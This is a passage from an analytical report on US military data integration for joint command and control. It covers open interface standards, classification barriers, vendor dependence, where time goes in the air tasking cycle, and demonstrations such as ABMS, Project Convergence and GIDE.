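These totals overstate the practical problem, because most of the pairs would be as useless as those in the old sensor-to-shooter slogan. If each of the 200 systems needed to connect with only ten others, 1,000 translators would be enough. That is still five times the number of adapters, but a large organization could build that many, which helps explain how the Pentagon has managed for so long by connecting systems one pair at a time.

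Translators are also harder to write when a contractor controls how other programs connect to a system. An application programming interface (API) is a defined access point through which one program requests data or actions from another. With a good API, an engineer can connect a new program without knowing how the old one works. But some of the APIs in the Pentagon's software are proprietary, and GAO found that these can restrict the government's ability to connect and update applications. Officials at CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, told GAO that their work with CJADC2 vendors to improve APIs had succeeded.

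The Army's systems typically need custom engineering before they can work together, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Army Wants Its Weapons Systems to Talk to Each Other* (2026). The Army said that efforts to integrate its platforms had "frequently failed", DefenseScoop reported in May 2026.

### Why common standards are hard to impose

The Pentagon has repeatedly tried to get everyone to use adapters, which are much cheaper than translators. In April 2022, for example, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council directed the military departments to conform to a common reference architecture for JADC2. But the program that pays for a standard interface often gets little of the benefit.

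The Pentagon's main remedy is the modular open systems approach. Designers divide a weapon into components with separate functions and use widely supported standards for the most important connections between them, so that the military can replace one component without redesigning the rest or returning to the original manufacturer. Standard wall sockets similarly let people plug in any household appliance anywhere in the country. When no open standard exists, the government can buy the rights to the technical data for an interface.

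GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) notes that Pentagon policy encouraged open specifications for weapon electronics 30 years ago. Congress later required this approach "to the maximum extent practicable", first for major programs entering development after January 1, 2019, and then for all others. Of the 20 programs GAO reviewed that had started under these laws, 14 reported using the approach to at least some extent, including all six Army programs. None of the 20 could show a formal analysis of the approach's costs and benefits.

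Without that analysis, program officials tended to focus on the costs they would face soonest, and they feared that open designs would raise development costs and lengthen schedules. But acquisition may account for only about 30 percent of what a weapon costs over its life. The savings from open designs mostly come later, in maintenance and upgrades, usually after the program manager who took the risk has moved on.

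The Navy and the Air Force are both adapting the same Navy missile, which homes in on enemy radars. The Navy's program decided that an open design was not practicable because it lacked the funding, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had analyzed the business case. The Air Force program first proposed repackaging the Navy's version to fit inside an F-35. The service's acquisition leaders rejected this because every later upgrade would have required extensive work to fit a proprietary design. They required a modular missile, and the program requested and received money for it. Air Force officials expect the missile to take longer and cost more to develop but to be much cheaper to modify. It is too early to check whether modifications will be cheaper, but the comparison shows that two programs with a similar technical starting point made opposite choices, depending on what senior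 officials demanded and funded.

Open designs are harder to introduce in old equipment. The Air Force wanted one for the new radar on its B-52 bombers, which are almost 70 years old, partly so that it could keep upgrading the radar beyond 2050. Program officials dropped the plan for most of the radar after concluding that opening up an existing proprietary design would cost too much. They still used open interfaces for the displays and the system that distributes information.

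The figure of 14 out of 20 is based on programs' own reports of openness and does not measure how many systems are connected. Some of those programs chose openness so that different companies could compete to supply parts. A missile can accept a new seeker from another manufacturer and still be unable to receive a target from an Army radar. Program officials also told GAO that publicly available interfaces may help an adversary find weaknesses.

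In May 2026 the Army tried a more forceful method. It announced a "Right to Integrate" policy and brought together about 600 people from the Army and more than 50 companies for three weeks, by ExecutiveGov (2026)'s count. They met at Fort Carson, Colorado, to connect over 70 Army capabilities through shared APIs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army pushes open-API architecture in Fort Carson hackathon*. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had met Ukrainian soldiers in Germany, and DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) reports that the Army borrowed heavily from the adaptable systems Ukraine built under Russian attack. The war with Iran added urgency because US forces needed integrated defenses against Iranian attack drones.

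The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told vendors that those who did not expose their interfaces and documentation would "not be able to join the ecosystem" (ExecutiveGov, *Army, Defense Firms Launch 'Right to Integrate' Hackathon Initiative*). At the Operation Jailbreak hackathon, engineers connected a system that predicts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards to Lattice, Anduril's command software (U.S. Army, *CSC2 'Breaks Out' at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak*). Soldiers overseas were already benefiting from some of the newly integrated systems less than a month after the effort was announced, the Washington Examiner reported on June 1, 2026 (*Army's effort to 'jailbreak' systems already reaching troops overseas*).

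This is good evidence that some connections had been missing for years mainly because no customer had insisted on them. It is weaker evidence that the whole military can be connected the same way. As Secretary of the Army, Driscoll had leverage over the Army's own equipment and suppliers, but he had no authority over the Navy's systems or Japan's. It is also unclear how well the connections will keep working as the companies update their products.

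### Permission to share

Command and control data tends to be highly classified because it often includes the current location of US and enemy forces and may reveal how the United States obtained the information. Each level of classification may have its own networks, so a message can fail to reach a system that would be able to read it.

To move data between classification levels, the Pentagon uses cross-domain solutions, which are controlled interfaces that transfer information automatically or with a person checking it. GAO found that the military departments can set the classification of their data, but that this does not give them the authority to arrange the necessary transfers between levels. Officials from the combatant commands and military departments said this lack of authority contributed to some of the largest delays in sharing data.

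Other tags control which countries can see a file. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes every country except the United States. Officials told GAO that a secret database critical to the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States has this tag, so two of the three partners cannot see it. A tag can be difficult to change, even when people agree that it was too restrictive or that sharing would serve US interests. Some of this caution is justified, because a source exposed by a leak may be lost for good. But people who apply tags get blamed for leaks and rarely for missed opportunities, so they are likely to apply too many.

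The intelligence agencies are another set of data owners. The US intelligence community has 18 organizations, some inside the Pentagon and some outside it. They have their own legal authorities and data standards. GAO found that the community often does not share its data with the wider Defense Department, and that the people building CJADC2 will have to work within the community's restrictions. The extra coordination could take too long in a fast operation.

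Allies complicate this further because every pair of countries on a network must agree to share data with each other. GAO gives the example of Australia and Japan. Even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both, combatant command officials said, the two cannot be in the same data-sharing environment unless they have also agreed to share with each other.

The translator formula also applies to countries. A coalition of the United States and ten partners contains 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs of countries, and 45 of those are between the partners. A multilateral agreement could cover many pairs, and NATO has common technical standards called Federated Mission Networking. But these standards only settle how allies would exchange data, and each government still decides what to release.

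### Zero trust, data catalogs and the missing repository

Traditional security protects the boundary of a network. Anyone inside can see much of its data, so each group of partners tends to need its own network. DoD OIG describes the alternative, data-centric security, which protects each piece of data separately. Each file carries tags that describe its contents and who may see it, and the system checks those tags whenever someone requests the file. This depends on zero trust, in which the network verifies every user, device and request instead of trusting those already inside. In principle, an Australian and a Japanese officer could then use the same network and see different files.

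However, the tags have to mean the same thing everywhere, and the tagging standard that DoD OIG recommended did not yet exist in July 2025. Zero trust can precisely enforce decisions about who sees what, but people still have to make those decisions.

Engineers also have to know that data exists before they can ask for it. On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The memorandum gave the department's components 30 days to deliver their federated data catalogs to CDAO. In a federated catalog, each organization keeps its own data and lists what it has, the interfaces to it, and how to get access. Hegseth also authorized CDAO to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that denies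 a CDAO request has seven days to justify the denial to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can take the dispute to the Deputy Secretary.

Hegseth's memorandum cites a May 2021 order that had already required the catalogs. The seven-day rule may matter more, because refusing now takes some effort, whereas before an office could often withhold data by not answering. The memorandum also calls for similar treatment of intelligence data, but the secretary has no authority over agencies outside the department, such as the CIA.

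Hegseth described some security approvals, testing and contracting rules as "blockers" and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, objects that this turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The objection is especially persuasive for connections between systems, because each new link is also a possible route for an attacker. *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026), an article from the Army's own systems engineering command, describes CJADC2 as creating "a vast attack surface". Some approvals are surely slower than necessary, but a board that judges them by speed alone would have trouble identifying which ones.

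In 2023 CDAO began work on a data integration layer, a system to connect the department's various data sources. After a change of leadership, CDAO officials described the layer as a computing environment that connects data where it already sits, and told GAO that the Pentagon would have no single repository or integration layer of any kind. The terminology is still confusing. In June 2026 Mills and Rosario wrote that the department was using CJADC2 to create "a Data Integration Layer".

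The decision against a central repository is probably right. Persuading owners to hand over their data would have been harder than persuading them to answer particular requests, and a successful intruder could have reached all the data in one place. But the Pentagon now has to maintain many connections, and each owner can still refuse requests.

In May 2024, CDAO announced its replacement plan, a purchasing scheme called Open DAGIR (Open Data Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories). It has three parts: shared infrastructure that can take on new tools quickly, applications that the government licenses from companies, and a buying process that moves successful prototypes into wider use. The scheme is meant to let many firms sell applications without each having to build its own infrastructure. This could make data easier to use once it is available, but it does not change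 who owns the data or who may see it.

### Dependence on one vendor

Buying two programs from the same company is often the easiest way to get them to exchange data. This explains much of the appeal of a platform like Maven, and also the worry about vendor lock-in that officials raised with GAO. GAO has found that lock-in can greatly increase the price of software licenses. It also thought that relying on a single provider for key data tools makes open standards harder to adopt. A dominant vendor's own format can become the standard by default.

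The military's dependence on AI companies raises concerns besides price. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces this dependence to decades of privatization and argues that it gives the companies an outsized role in how the country fights. A supplier may also leave or be expelled. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, and Toh and Mullins write that in October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had adequately replaced the company's AI models.

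Even so, there is a reasonable case for accepting a dominant vendor, at least for a while. The Pentagon's alternative to Palantir was its existing dependence on many contractors, each controlling the interfaces of its own radar, aircraft or radio, rather than an open market. A single company that supplies the shared software has to translate data between these systems within its own product, and its customers get the result now.

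Several firms can share the work, but this takes coordination. The Air Force made the five companies helping to design its battle management network equal partners so that no single contractor would determine the design, and it kept the power to break ties. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build applications for its new command software (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). If one firm controls the layer these applications run on, they would still depend on that firm, as would the outside applications planned for Maven.

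Much of this disagreement is about who controls the data and the interfaces. If the government owns its data in a documented format and other firms can connect to the platform without the incumbent's help, replacing the platform would be expensive and unpleasant but possible. Hegseth's memorandum sets roughly this standard for new AI purchases by requiring interfaces and documentation good enough for outsiders to integrate "without prime contractor support". Relying on one vendor looks like an acceptable risk if program managers enforce the standard, though the history of open architectures gives some reason to doubt that they will.

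### Software, hardware and decisions

These obstacles fall into three groups according to what it takes to remove them.

| Type | Obstacles | What removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Different message formats; different meanings for the same term; missing adapters | Engineers who write, test and maintain code |
| Physical | Incompatible radios and antennas; limited bandwidth; jamming; the risk that a transmission reveals a position | New equipment on each platform; sometimes nothing fully does |
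| Decisions by people with authority | Classification levels; NOFORN and other release tags; intelligence agencies' control of their data; agreements between allies; contractors' rights over interfaces; funding for open designs | Someone with the power to say yes, and a reason to |

A proprietary API belongs in the last row, even though it involves software, when engineers could build the connection in a week but the contract does not let them. Missing tags on shared files are a similar case, because software can apply tags to a million files once officials have agreed on what the tags mean.

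The F-22 ran into all three types of problem. Its data link used a format that other aircraft could not read. The software problem was solved first, and by December 2020 a gateway could translate the format. But an aircraft had to carry the gateway, and the Air Force then left the F-22 out of the first version of its tanker relay. By 2022 the F-22 had its own Link 16 transmitter on board, but the FAA had not yet approved its use.

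That order is probably common. Software is also where AI that writes code should help most, since it could make adapters, and perhaps even thousands of separate translators, cheap to produce. People would still have to check the translations, and faster programming would do little to speed up a tanker's hardware upgrade.

It is hardest to predict how long decisions will take. Physical changes take a minimum amount of time because mechanics can only work on so many aircraft at once, but an official can change a release tag in an afternoon or refuse to for ten years. The Army's contractors opened interfaces within weeks once Driscoll insisted and a war had made the need obvious. Pentagon policy had already called for open architectures, which require much the same thing, for three decades.

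## Where the time goes in military planning

Connecting two systems speeds up a headquarters only if its staff were waiting for data, rather than for a meeting, a commander's approval or an aircraft. The best-documented case is the air tasking cycle, the recurring process of about 72 hours that turns targets and available aircraft into a day's flying orders. In a July 2026 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined each stage of the cycle to find where an AI decision support system could save time. They did the same for the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery.

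The tools in the study are hypothetical, and the time savings are the study's own estimates, based on doctrine, interviews, commercial delivery software and the Army's experience with Maven. The study is therefore better evidence of what the work involves than of how fast it could become.

### From guidance to flying orders

*Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 paper by three Air Force majors, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, gives an hour-by-hour timeline for a war with 600 sorties (individual flights) a day. The majors relied on draft Air Force procedures and interviews with instructors and planners, and stressed that all the times were notional. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the process and its timeline were about the same in the Air Force's 2024 manual. The table combines the two accounts.

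| Stage | Hours before the flying day begins | People involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Strategy staff, following the commanders' intent | A directive that sets the day's priorities |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Targeting staff, lawyers and representatives of each part of the force; the air commander approves | One ranked list of targets |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Attack planners and flying units; the air commander approves | A master plan that matches aircraft and weapons to targets |
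| Order production | 18 to 12 | Production team | The air tasking order and its supporting instructions |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Flying units and operations staff | The flights themselves |
| Assessment | During and after the flights | Intelligence staff | Damage reports, which feed into later target lists |

Suppose the air commander wants to destroy an enemy radar. The strategy staff first write a directive that ranks air defenses above other targets, such as supply depots. The land, sea and air headquarters then nominate targets, and the targeting staff merge the nominations into a draft list that includes the radar.

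In the majors' timeline, getting that draft approved takes about nine more hours. The head of the targeting team reviews it, military lawyers check it, representatives of the different forces meet to discuss it, senior planners discuss it again, and the air commander hears a briefing and approves it. Conner and colleagues called the three middle steps largely redundant.

Staff do most of this work in Excel and PowerPoint. Copies at different commands become inconsistent, partly because classification rules can prevent staff from all editing the same file. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a planner with an old copy could send aircraft to bomb a site that someone else has already moved to the no-strike list.

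Once the radar is on the approved list, planners choose a weapon that will do the required damage and an aircraft that can deliver it. They rarely know exactly what will be available on the day, so flying units usually promise a set number of sorties with a general-purpose load of weapons. If hitting the radar takes a different weapon, someone has to contact the unit and arrange it.

Allocation means fitting all the missions together. The strike on the radar may need fighter escorts, jamming aircraft and a refueling tanker, which other missions also need. The air commander approves the master plan about 24 hours before the flying day. The production team then adds call signs, radio frequencies and refueling times, and units receive the finished order 12 hours before the flying day begins.

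The staff can never concentrate on one order, because a new one comes out every 24 hours and each order's 72 hours overlap with parts of four others. When Conner and colleagues modeled the workload, the production team and one of the attack-planning teams needed about twice their allotted staff at peak times. The steps are also mostly sequential, so a late directive can delay everything after it.

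### Why the target list locks

The target list locks 36 hours before execution because planners cannot allocate aircraft to a list that keeps changing. If the commander adds a target 30 hours before execution, planners have to take aircraft from another mission, which then needs replacements. The replacements may need a different tanker at a different time, and that may leave a third mission short of fuel. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, people have time to work through these changes only in the simplest cases.

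During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its commander, General Tommy Franks, was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had just become priorities.

Commanders can also use dynamic targeting, in which they direct aircraft that are on call or already in the air to targets outside the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe its capacity as quite limited. But *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study for the Air Force, found that 79 percent of the aimpoints in 2003 were on targets that planners had handled outside the cycle. Many aircraft took off without a fixed target and waited for someone to find one.

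Forces can therefore strike a target less than 72 hours after spotting it. Shortening the 72-hour cycle would mainly help with planned strikes, which are more efficient and less risky because the tankers, escorts and weapons fit the target.

### What faster software could save

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the largest time savings in three steps. In target development, they expect gains like those of the XVIII Airborne Corps, which reportedly used Maven to do targeting with 20 people instead of the 2,000 it had once taken. Software could produce an allocation plan in minutes, and with human review that step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. They expect order production to become almost a push-button operation, followed by a check.

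They do not expect AI to reliably choose weapons or plan each mission's tactics, although it could collect the information planners need. AI is improving so fast that this view may soon look too cautious.

Software that can redo the allocation in minutes could also loosen the 36-hour lock. This may matter more to a commander than a shorter cycle, since Franks complained that the plan was hard to change, not that it took too long to write.

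A general rule shows how much the whole cycle would gain. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. At its upper estimate of 18 hours, allocation takes a quarter of the 72-hour cycle, so p is 0.25. If software cuts those 18 hours to 3, s is 6. The table treats the stages as sequential for illustration.

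| Change | p | s | Hours left | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation falls from 18 hours to 3 | 0.25 | 6 | 57 | 1.26 times |
| Allocation takes no time at all | 0.25 | Unlimited | 54 | 1.33 times |
| Everything from target development to order production becomes ten times faster | 0.67 | 10 | 28.8 | 2.5 times |
| Everything from target development to order production takes no time at all | 0.67 | Unlimited | 24 | 3 times |

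An AI that allocated aircraft perfectly and instantly would make the cycle only a third faster. The stages overlap in practice, so the saving would be smaller if another task had to run alongside allocation and took as long.

The last two rows are based on 48 hours, the elapsed time between the start of target development and the release of the order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but that figure counts the overlap between target development and allocation twice.

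Even in the last row, 24 hours remain, with 12 for guidance and 12 between the release of the order and the start of flying. Commanders could shorten both, but doing so has drawbacks. Lingel and colleagues explain that squadrons get their orders more than ten hours ahead so they can plan their missions in detail, which reduces their risk.

Guidance, by contrast, is slow because a commander has to decide which of several competing objectives should come first. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan who had used language models in long-range planning wrote in the defense magazine War on the Rocks that AI "synthesizes brilliantly" but that synthesis could not settle those priorities. A better model might well give good advice on them, but a commander would still have to accept it.

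Software that produces a plan in minutes may not make planning faster, because staff can spend the hours saved comparing alternatives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry more that leaders will see how fast the software is and cut the time and people available for difficult judgments. Staff may also stop double-checking information because they assume the system has done it.

### Ammunition for the guns

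If Maven helps artillery units fire faster, they will also run out of ammunition faster. Army staff resupply them in four steps:

1. They forecast how much ammunition the units will need.
2. They collect reports of what each unit has left and expects to use over the next 72 hours.
3. They check the reports against what is available and write an order.
4. They plan how to move the ammunition, which requires trucks, drivers, safe roads and the agreement of commanders whose areas the trucks will cross.

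Maven already holds most of what staff need for the forecast, because it contains the planned targets. But the stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and the Army is working on a digital replacement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding stocks, transport and a live map of routes to Maven, so that it could keep an up-to-date draft order ready for a commander's approval and produce a delivery plan in minutes. The partial-speedup rule applies here too, since the trucks would still take as long to drive to the guns.

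Some commands already use AI for logistics. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reports that the commanders of US nuclear and mobility forces credit it with giving them more and better options for moving and sustaining their forces. One of them said that their staffs now "get to meaningful conversations sooner", so the time saved is in preparing for those conversations, which still have to take place.

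### Which pilots can fire the missile

The software for both cases largely exists. FedEx, UPS and Amazon assign huge numbers of packages to vehicles every day and revise the schedule when an urgent package comes in. A similar algorithm could treat bombs as packages, air bases as warehouses and targets as addresses. The comparison is imperfect because an enemy can shoot at the aircraft and move the targets. Adapting the software would take substantial work, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it is clear how to do it.

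RAND's research on mission planning also suggests that the algorithms are not the main obstacle. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with conventional optimization for routing aircraft through enemy air defenses. The AI usually did worse on fixed problems but responded better when threats changed. The results show that conventional optimization can already handle much of the work, but they are nearly three years old and are weak evidence about current models, which can also write and run optimization programs.

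Unlike the military, delivery companies also have current information on every vehicle, warehouse and worker. The Pentagon has made significant progress over two decades in sharing surveillance data and the locations of its own units. It has made relatively little progress in sharing the mundane facts that units often keep in their own spreadsheets, such as how much ammunition is in a depot, which trucks have drivers and which aircraft are fit to fly.

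Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four AGM-158B cruise missiles. The planning software finds a squadron with two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots who are free to fly them. But pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile. If the software has no access to their records, somebody has to contact the squadron to find out whether the plan will work.

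A much more capable AI would have the same problem. It might notice the gap sooner and write the message itself, but it could not deduce a pilot's training record from the other data, so someone at the squadron would still have to reply. Planners face many such questions at the last minute. For instance, if a ship reports that half of its launch cells have failed, they need to know which missiles are in the other half.

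The units are reluctant to share their data partly because they worry that outsiders will misread it, overlook its limitations or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable but want the units to help build the data feeds instead of restricting access. Someone would have to digitize the reports, put them in a standard format and keep them current.

RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) similarly describes the need for an "information foundation" of tagged, secure and accessible data, without which AI would achieve little in joint command and control. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how Air Force analysts combine different kinds of intelligence to find and track enemy targets, and concluded that the datasets behind AI tools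 also need careful preparation and labeling.

Warren and colleagues also found signs of "tool fatigue" and advised the Air Force to favor AI tools that fit into existing workflows. This is a sensible way to get people to use a tool, but it limits how much time the tool can save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the real benefit comes from changing how staffs work and who makes decisions. The Air Force could do both by starting with familiar tasks and making larger changes later, which is roughly what Warren and colleagues recommend.

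The Air Force has been modernizing its planning software for years. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list seven efforts, including a cloud-based suite called KRADOS that is meant to replace software dating from the late 1990s. As far as they could tell, KRADOS was the only one of the seven working with live or nearly live data in actual operations centers.

### Meetings and approvals

Lingel and colleagues, who visited air operations centers and interviewed their staff in 2019, emphasize meetings more than CSET does. They found that coordination among commanders, headquarters and different parts of the force took up much of the 72-hour planning cycle. The centers had more than 40 applications, but the two most widely installed, a chat program and a set of ordinary office products, had no interface with the rest, so staff here also had to move data between systems by hand.

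Some of these meetings exist because the participants have different information, and shared data could shorten or replace them. In others, people decide whose target gets the available aircraft or whether a strike is lawful. Better data would help them prepare, but they would still have to agree on a decision.

Operations in space and cyberspace add delays outside the air tasking cycle. Some need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. Getting into an enemy's network can take far longer than 72 hours, and some satellites are in the right position only at certain times.

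RAND was concerned that the United States would probably be on the defensive in a war with China or Russia, trying to stop a plan already in motion. Lingel and colleagues point out that a 72-hour cycle would work badly against an opponent who could achieve its objectives in 60 hours. By the arithmetic above, cutting allocation to three hours would shorten the cycle to 57 hours, barely fast enough.

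Approvals took much longer than 72 hours in parts of the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, Beckett (2020) interviewed five Army and Air Force officers who knew the targeting process firsthand. Four called it unresponsive. One said that getting Central Command to approve the choice of weapons took "weeks". Another said that targets went through at least seven organizations for vetting, and a third said that separate organizations repeated the same intelligence reviews and damage estimates.

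Beckett blamed a lack of capacity to process intelligence, a shortage of surveillance aircraft and redundant vetting. AI could clearly help with processing intelligence. Beckett hoped it would also find more targets per surveillance flight, and that faster identification might speed up vetting or even make it unnecessary. The hope about vetting seems optimistic. Accurate shared data might persuade some organizations to stop repeating each other's checks, but they would still have the authority to object.

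One US strike cell in Iraq became much faster without better AI by inventing a procedure called "Planned Dynamic", which bypassed joint doctrine and led to strikes in as little as three hours. The evidence comes from five interviews, which is a small sample. But other targets in the campaign needed days of coordination, so the procedure probably saved more time on some strikes than instant allocation would save in the air tasking cycle.

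## Demonstrations and experiments since 2019

Most of the Pentagon's tests since 2019 started with the technology, whereas the strike cell in Iraq got faster by changing its own procedure mid-campaign. Engineers connected sensors, commanders and weapons for a few days, usually on a test range, and officials then described how fast information had moved between them. Many of these connections lasted only as long as the event. Other tests used the networks that headquarters rely on every day, and staff kept the software afterwards.

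### The Air Force's ABMS events

The Air Force first tested its battle management network, ABMS, over three days in December 2019 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Drones converted from F-16 fighters simulated cruise missiles attacking the United States. According to C4ISRNet's *The US Air Force tested its Advanced Battle Management System* (2020), F-22s, Air Force and Navy F-35s, a Navy destroyer, an Army rocket artillery unit and special operators shared data in real time in ways they could not in actual operations.

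About 26 of the 28 capabilities in the test worked at least partly. Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, thought this success rate was too high for such an early test and wanted the team to take more risks. The standard for success was also low, since Preston Dunlap, who managed ABMS, had given engineers three and a half months to connect whatever they could and was happy "even with 10 percent solutions".

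The F-22 and the F-35 exchanged data by flying over a ground rig with radios for both of their data links. This showed that existing equipment could translate between the two links and keep the data secure. Fighters over enemy territory would not have a ground rig below them, so the Air Force still had to get the translator into the air, which it tried a year later with its gateway. In the ground-rig test, an AC-130 gunship also passed data through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and staff tried command software that ran in the cloud instead of in an operations center. Special Operations Command brought robot dogs for patrolling, but nobody managed to connect their video feeds.

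The second event was much larger. It ran from August 31 to September 3, 2020, according to The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles*. Space Daily's *Air Force destroys surrogate cruise missile in hypervelocity projectile test* reports that it involved 35 military platforms, 30 locations, four national test ranges and 70 industry teams. Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020) describes a four-phase script in which a crisis with Russia began with early warnings and grew to include cyberattacks, interference with US satellites, and six cruise missiles aimed at the United States. In the last phase, US forces practiced moving around the country.

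The event addressed a problem at Northern Command, the headquarters that defends the US homeland. One of its officers described the existing practice as a "12-minute-long telephone game". One person watched a radar, another watched the positions of friendly forces, and they called each other. The colonel who had to decide then combined the data mentally. In the demonstration, shared displays brought together about 60 kinds of data feed, and Roper said the kill chain took seconds instead of minutes. An Army howitzer shot down one of the mock cruise missiles with a very fast projectile.

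The problems were more informative than the shootdown. The team struggled all day with dropped connections between the four test ranges, caused partly by the weather. The AI tools that proposed courses of action also fell short. Roper said, "I would not give it the check box", although operators from several commands would gladly have taken the tools as they were. General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, left convinced that AI could make recommendations commanders could rely on.

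Roper's verdict on the AI is out of date because it concerned software from 2020. The finding about dropped connections is more lasting, since better AI would not stop weather from interrupting them. The Air Force was working on a partial remedy that would store data with the user during an outage and update it once the connection returned. A unit would keep its records but would be working from old information during the outage.

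VanHerck thought the cloud systems for sharing information could be in service within a year. The Air Force had planned an event about every four months, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Navy, Army conduct first real-world test of Advanced Battle Management*. But Congress gave ABMS only $159 million of the $302 million the Air Force requested for fiscal 2021. C4ISRNet's *Air Force curtails ABMS demos after budget slashed by Congress* (2021) reports that the Air Force then canceled the sixth event, planned with Australia.

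GAO found that ABMS had delivered no new capabilities by January 2023. Its cloud-based command software for North American air defense, whose commands include VanHerck's headquarters, began quarterly releases that June, almost three years after the demonstration. The first five releases were for developmental testing. The Air Force's test center postponed an operational assessment planned for the sixth because the software was immature, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, which covers fiscal 2024. No operational testing had been scheduled for any other part of ABMS.

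### Project Convergence and the 20-second claim

The Army held its first Project Convergence in August and September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with a scenario set in 2035. A chain of AI programs turned sensor data into targeting information and picked a weapon. C4ISRNet's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Army officials claimed this cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The result depended on network quality and the number of hops the data made.

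This is a sixtyfold improvement, but only in part of the kill chain. The measured time ran from when a sensor collected the data to when a weapon system received the order to engage. It excluded the shell's flight and any check of what the shell had hit.

General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, had used nearly the same number before the exercise. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* quotes him saying that Army experiments had cut the time to "less than 20 seconds". His figure covered the time until the artillery opened fire, which is later than the order to engage. When officials use one round number for two different intervals, it is more likely to be a best case or a slogan than a careful average.

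The demonstrations on September 21 and 23 were also small, with two sensors, two shooters and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. That makes four possible sensor-shooter connections, few enough for engineers to prepare by hand. Roque (2020), who watched the September 23 demonstration for the defense publication Janes, reported that the event brought together 34 technologies and that the demonstration had multiple misfires.

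Later events were bigger. The 2021 experiment brought in systems from the Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, and the Army planned to include more than 250 technologies from the US military and its allies in 2022, according to GAO. That is closer to the scale of the real problem, but the count does not show how many of the technologies exchanged data, or how well. By Capstone 5, in the spring of 2025, the Army was using the series to test an early version of its next command system with an armored battalion in the California desert.

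Army officials told GAO that the purpose of Project Convergence was to find shortfalls and help set priorities. A test with misfires can do that well, so it would be unfair to judge the series only by what stayed in use. But its best-known result, the 20-second figure, is poor evidence of how fast an Army unit could act in a war.

Much less is public about the Navy's Project Overmatch, which GAO described in 2023 as largely classified. The project aims to provide common infrastructure and software tools for naval operations, and the Navy also intends these to help its ships and Marines work better with Army and Air Force weapons. Navy officials told GAO that they were addressing the Navy's own gaps at the time. GAO's 2025 audit again described the project's purpose but gave no results. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the project is well ahead of the other services' efforts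 or well behind them.

### Experiments on live networks

CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, runs the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), an earlier series that it restarted in 2023. GAO reports that CDAO had held 12 experiments by the time of the 2025 audit, about one every three months. They covered sharing data among the combatant commands, finding and striking targets across services and domains, and sharing data with allies.

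Each event focused on one mission or region and used live data on operational networks. This is a harder test than a demonstration on a range, where engineers can agree on formats beforehand and choose data that everyone is allowed to see. On a live network, they have to work with existing permissions, gaps and errors. A tool that works in such a test is also much easier to adopt, because it is already on the network that headquarters staff use.

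One experiment dealt with routine data that planners often lack. To find out whether a plan was feasible, Central Command's planners used to collect information from the operations and logistics staffs and combine it in documents and slides. CDAO connected the two data systems so that planners could see at once where a course of action might run into supply problems, and adjust it. Some other commands adopted the same capability.

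Central Command also credited GIDE with the tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. This figure measures capacity, not the number of targets the command struck. GAO did not publish the starting number, so the increase could have been from 5 targets to 50 or from 100 to 1,000. GAO also did not say whether the command's error rate had changed.

The figure still deserves more weight than the Army's 20 seconds because it comes from the headquarters that used the tools and describes their effect after adoption rather than in a demonstration for visitors. Even if the true increase was only threefold, it changed Central Command's daily work.

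#### The "minimum viable capability"

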